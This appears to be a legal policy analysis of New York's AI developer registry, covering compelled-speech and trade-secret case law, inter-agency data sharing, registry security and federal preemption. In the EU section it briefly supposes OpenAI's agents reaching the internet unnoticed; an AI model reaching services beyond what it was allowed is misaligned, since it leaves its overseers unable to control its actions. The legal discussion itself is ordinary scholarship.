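The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts have extended that protection to companies. Courts are most tolerant of rules that require a company to disclose plain facts about its own products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

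The Supreme Court limited that tolerance in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Court held that the centres were likely to win their challenge because the notice concerned the state's services instead of their own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

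The case closest to AI safety reports is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and the reports were to be made public. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. In 2025 California agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

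New York requires developers to state facts when they register, and it publishes only a list of the companies that filed. A developer could make a stronger case against the duty to publish a safety framework and risk assessments than against registration, because people disagree strongly about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The state would answer that each developer writes its own framework and describes its own practices. If a court struck down the publication duty, the registry could survive, because the New York State Senate's text keeps the rest of the act in force if one part is invalid. Officials would still have the list of companies, but they would have much less to enforce against them.

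A filing requirement is easier to defend if the filings are confidential, because nobody can mistake them for the company's public message, but a court can still strike it down. California used to require charities to disclose their largest donors confidentially to the attorney general. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck this down as a burden on freedom of association. The state had collected the names from about 60,000 charities a year but had rarely used them to investigate fraud, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. A company's shareholders have a weaker claim to anonymity than a charity's donors. Still, a registry office risks a lawsuit if it collects information that it never uses or fails to protect.

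In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing that the law compelled speech and took trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had described its secrets only in general terms. No court appears to have ruled on a duty like New York's, which hasn't yet taken effect.

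### Trade secrets

The leading case on secrets in government registries is Monsanto's challenge to a pesticide law. The law required companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before selling a pesticide, and it let the agency use some of that data to assess competitors' products. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property, but that any right to compensation depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so using or disclosing data submitted in those years could require compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because the law by then explicitly allowed such use and disclosure.

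Before a registry office collects any information, it should tell developers who will see each item. Suppose New York promised in 2027 to keep training compute confidential, and the legislature decided in 2030 to publish it. The state could publish new filings under the new rule, but it might have to compensate developers for publishing the old ones if the figures were trade secrets.

Warning companies that their data may be published doesn't always protect the government from a takings claim. Massachusetts told tobacco companies that they would have to disclose each brand's ingredients and that it might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that this would take the companies' trade secrets, even though they knew the condition and could have stopped selling there. A state that wanted to publish the architecture or exact data mix of every frontier model would risk the same ruling.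 Sharing those details confidentially with another agency is less risky, because a secret keeps most of its value as long as competitors don't learn it.

### Sharing data with other agencies

The registry can expose violations of older laws only if the agencies that enforce those laws can see its entries. An entry listing 60,000 chips might be very useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, though it means little to a state official who handles company filings. However, companies will word their entries more guardedly as more agencies gain access to them. Calder's lawyers might list the name, number and supplier of every chip for a safety office, but write only "standard commercial hardware" if they knew export prosecutors would read the entry.

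Other government databases have settled this conflict in different ways.

| Rule | Example | What prosecutors get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sharing | Federal list of gamblers before 1968 | The whole list, on request | People avoid registering or say as little as possible |
| Sharing for a specific case | Federal tax returns; for most crimes unrelated to tax, prosecutors need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer filed | The records of a person they already suspect | They can't search for violations nobody suspects |
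| Limits on use as evidence | Federal firearms register since 1968 | Records they can't use to prove the filer's past crimes | They need other evidence |
| Almost no use in enforcement | Pilots' confidential safety reports to NASA | Accidents and crimes only | Some people escape punishment |

NASA has received more than two million reports under the last of these arrangements, many of them about mistakes that no inspector would have found. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks takes a similar approach. It requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report serious attacks, but generally stops governments from acting against a company based solely on what it reported.

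A limit on use can be narrow or broad. A narrow limit stops prosecutors from showing a registry entry to a jury but lets them use other evidence they find by following it up. A broad limit bars that evidence too. According to Braswell, prosecutors then have to prove that all their evidence came from independent sources, and they can lose evidence they obtained properly. Proving this would be very hard if 40 officials had read Calder's entry.

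How much sharing registry data reduces developers' candour also depends on what the registry asks. Sharing compute and chip figures would probably have little effect, because a developer can't be vague about a number and a false one is risky if a cloud company has the invoices. Sharing descriptions of incidents and test results could reduce candour more, because a company can make them much less useful without writing anything false.

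The best arrangement is probably to set different sharing rules for different types of data. Any agency could see who a developer is and who owns it. The export bureau could routinely receive chip and compute figures, under terms that developers knew in advance. Incident descriptions would go to safety officials, who could pass them on for a stated reason. The state would promise not to use a prompt and honest report as its main evidence against the company that sent it, but the promise shouldn't cover a company that hid the incident until an employee exposed it.

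### New York's rules on sharing

New York has come closer to open sharing. When the registration office decides whether to pass on incident reports or summaries of internal risk, it may consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't have to. The act doesn't limit what the recipient does with a report or require anyone to tell the developer. Other laws still apply, so a safety incident report filed by Calder could become evidence in a consumer protection case.

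The act protects these documents from the public better than it protects them from prosecutors. The exemption from the state's public records law also covers any report the office sends to another government body. But the exemption doesn't bind federal agencies or other states, so it doesn't solve the confidentiality problem with the proposed platform for exchanging reports between states.

The act has two drafting gaps. First, it exempts from disclosure the reports on internal risk that developers make under section 1421, but the duty to send those reports is in section 1422. A court would probably correct the error, and the state's general exemption for trade secrets would cover some of the content. Second, registration statements have no special exemption. The act keeps contact details off the published list, but it doesn't say whether a journalist could request the names of a private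 developer's owners. The office could settle both points by regulation or ask the legislature to amend the act.

### The registry as a target

New York's registry would mostly contain contact details and ownership lists, which a thief could use for fraud, for example by posing as a state official and writing to the right person at each company. The summaries of internal risk are more sensitive because they may describe weaknesses in a model that its developer hasn't fixed. The act requires the office to take "all reasonable precautions" to protect reports on internal use and to limit access to authorised staff. It sets no equivalent standard for incident reports or registration statements.

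The registry McKernon and colleagues proposed would be a much better target. It would describe how each developer protects its weights, how large its computing clusters are and which cloud companies it uses. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to steal a model could compare every developer's defences and choose the weakest. McKernon and colleagues want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", but they also hope governments will share information quickly across borders in an emergency. Each government that holds a copy would be another place the data could be stolen from.

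This has come close to happening in another industry. In January 2024, hackers got into a system where CISA, the US agency that advises others on cybersecurity, stored information from across the chemical industry, including plants' security plans. CISA found no sign that the hackers had taken anything, but it warned the companies that the hackers might have seen the plans.

The surest way to protect the material is not to collect it. Enforcement officials rarely need a description of Calder's access controls until they have a reason to investigate Calder. Calder could keep the description, and the registry could record only its date and a digital fingerprint of the file. If officials later asked for the file, they could use the fingerprint to check that Calder hadn't changed it. They couldn't search all the descriptions at once, but that loss seems worth accepting for this field.

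### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can also end a state registry. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject even if it sets no rules of its own.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. The order specifically mentions laws that force developers to disclose or report information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. It also threatens some states' broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. A draft of the Great American AI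 Act followed in June, with a three-year freeze.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so New York's act stands unless Congress or a court overrides it. The task force could argue that the act interferes with trade between states, since most frontier developers are based elsewhere. The state could reasonably answer that the act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It could also point out that in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farms in other states.

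The effect of a federal override would depend on its wording. A freeze on state laws about AI development would probably suspend New York's registration requirement, along with the summaries of internal risk and the fees that fund the office. The state could keep the entries it had, but companies would no longer have to update them. New York could still enforce its general fraud and consumer protection laws, but officials would know less about the companies involved.

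A federal registry that replaced the state ones could be an improvement. It would cover developers with no business in New York, and its staff could more easily compare entries with export licences and the register of laboratories. States would be worse off if the federal office didn't share its entries, or shared them only when it had no plans to act itself. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to create one national form that state attorneys general have a right to see. The worst outcome for enforcement would be a freeze on state registries with no federal replacement, because companies could then stop filing with the states and not have to file anywhere else.

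### How the EU differs

The EU puts more of its limits on officials in the AI Act itself. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect trade secrets and source code, and must delete data once they no longer need it for its original purpose. New York's act has no general rule on deletion.

Companies also have a limited right to silence in Europe that they lack in the United States. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but can't force it to admit that it broke the law. If courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could ask OpenAI when its agents reached the internet and who knew about it, but couldn't make the company say whether it had failed to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission might still be able to prove a violation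 from the company's documents.

A developer can reply to the Commission's findings before the Commission decides on a fine, and can challenge any fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.
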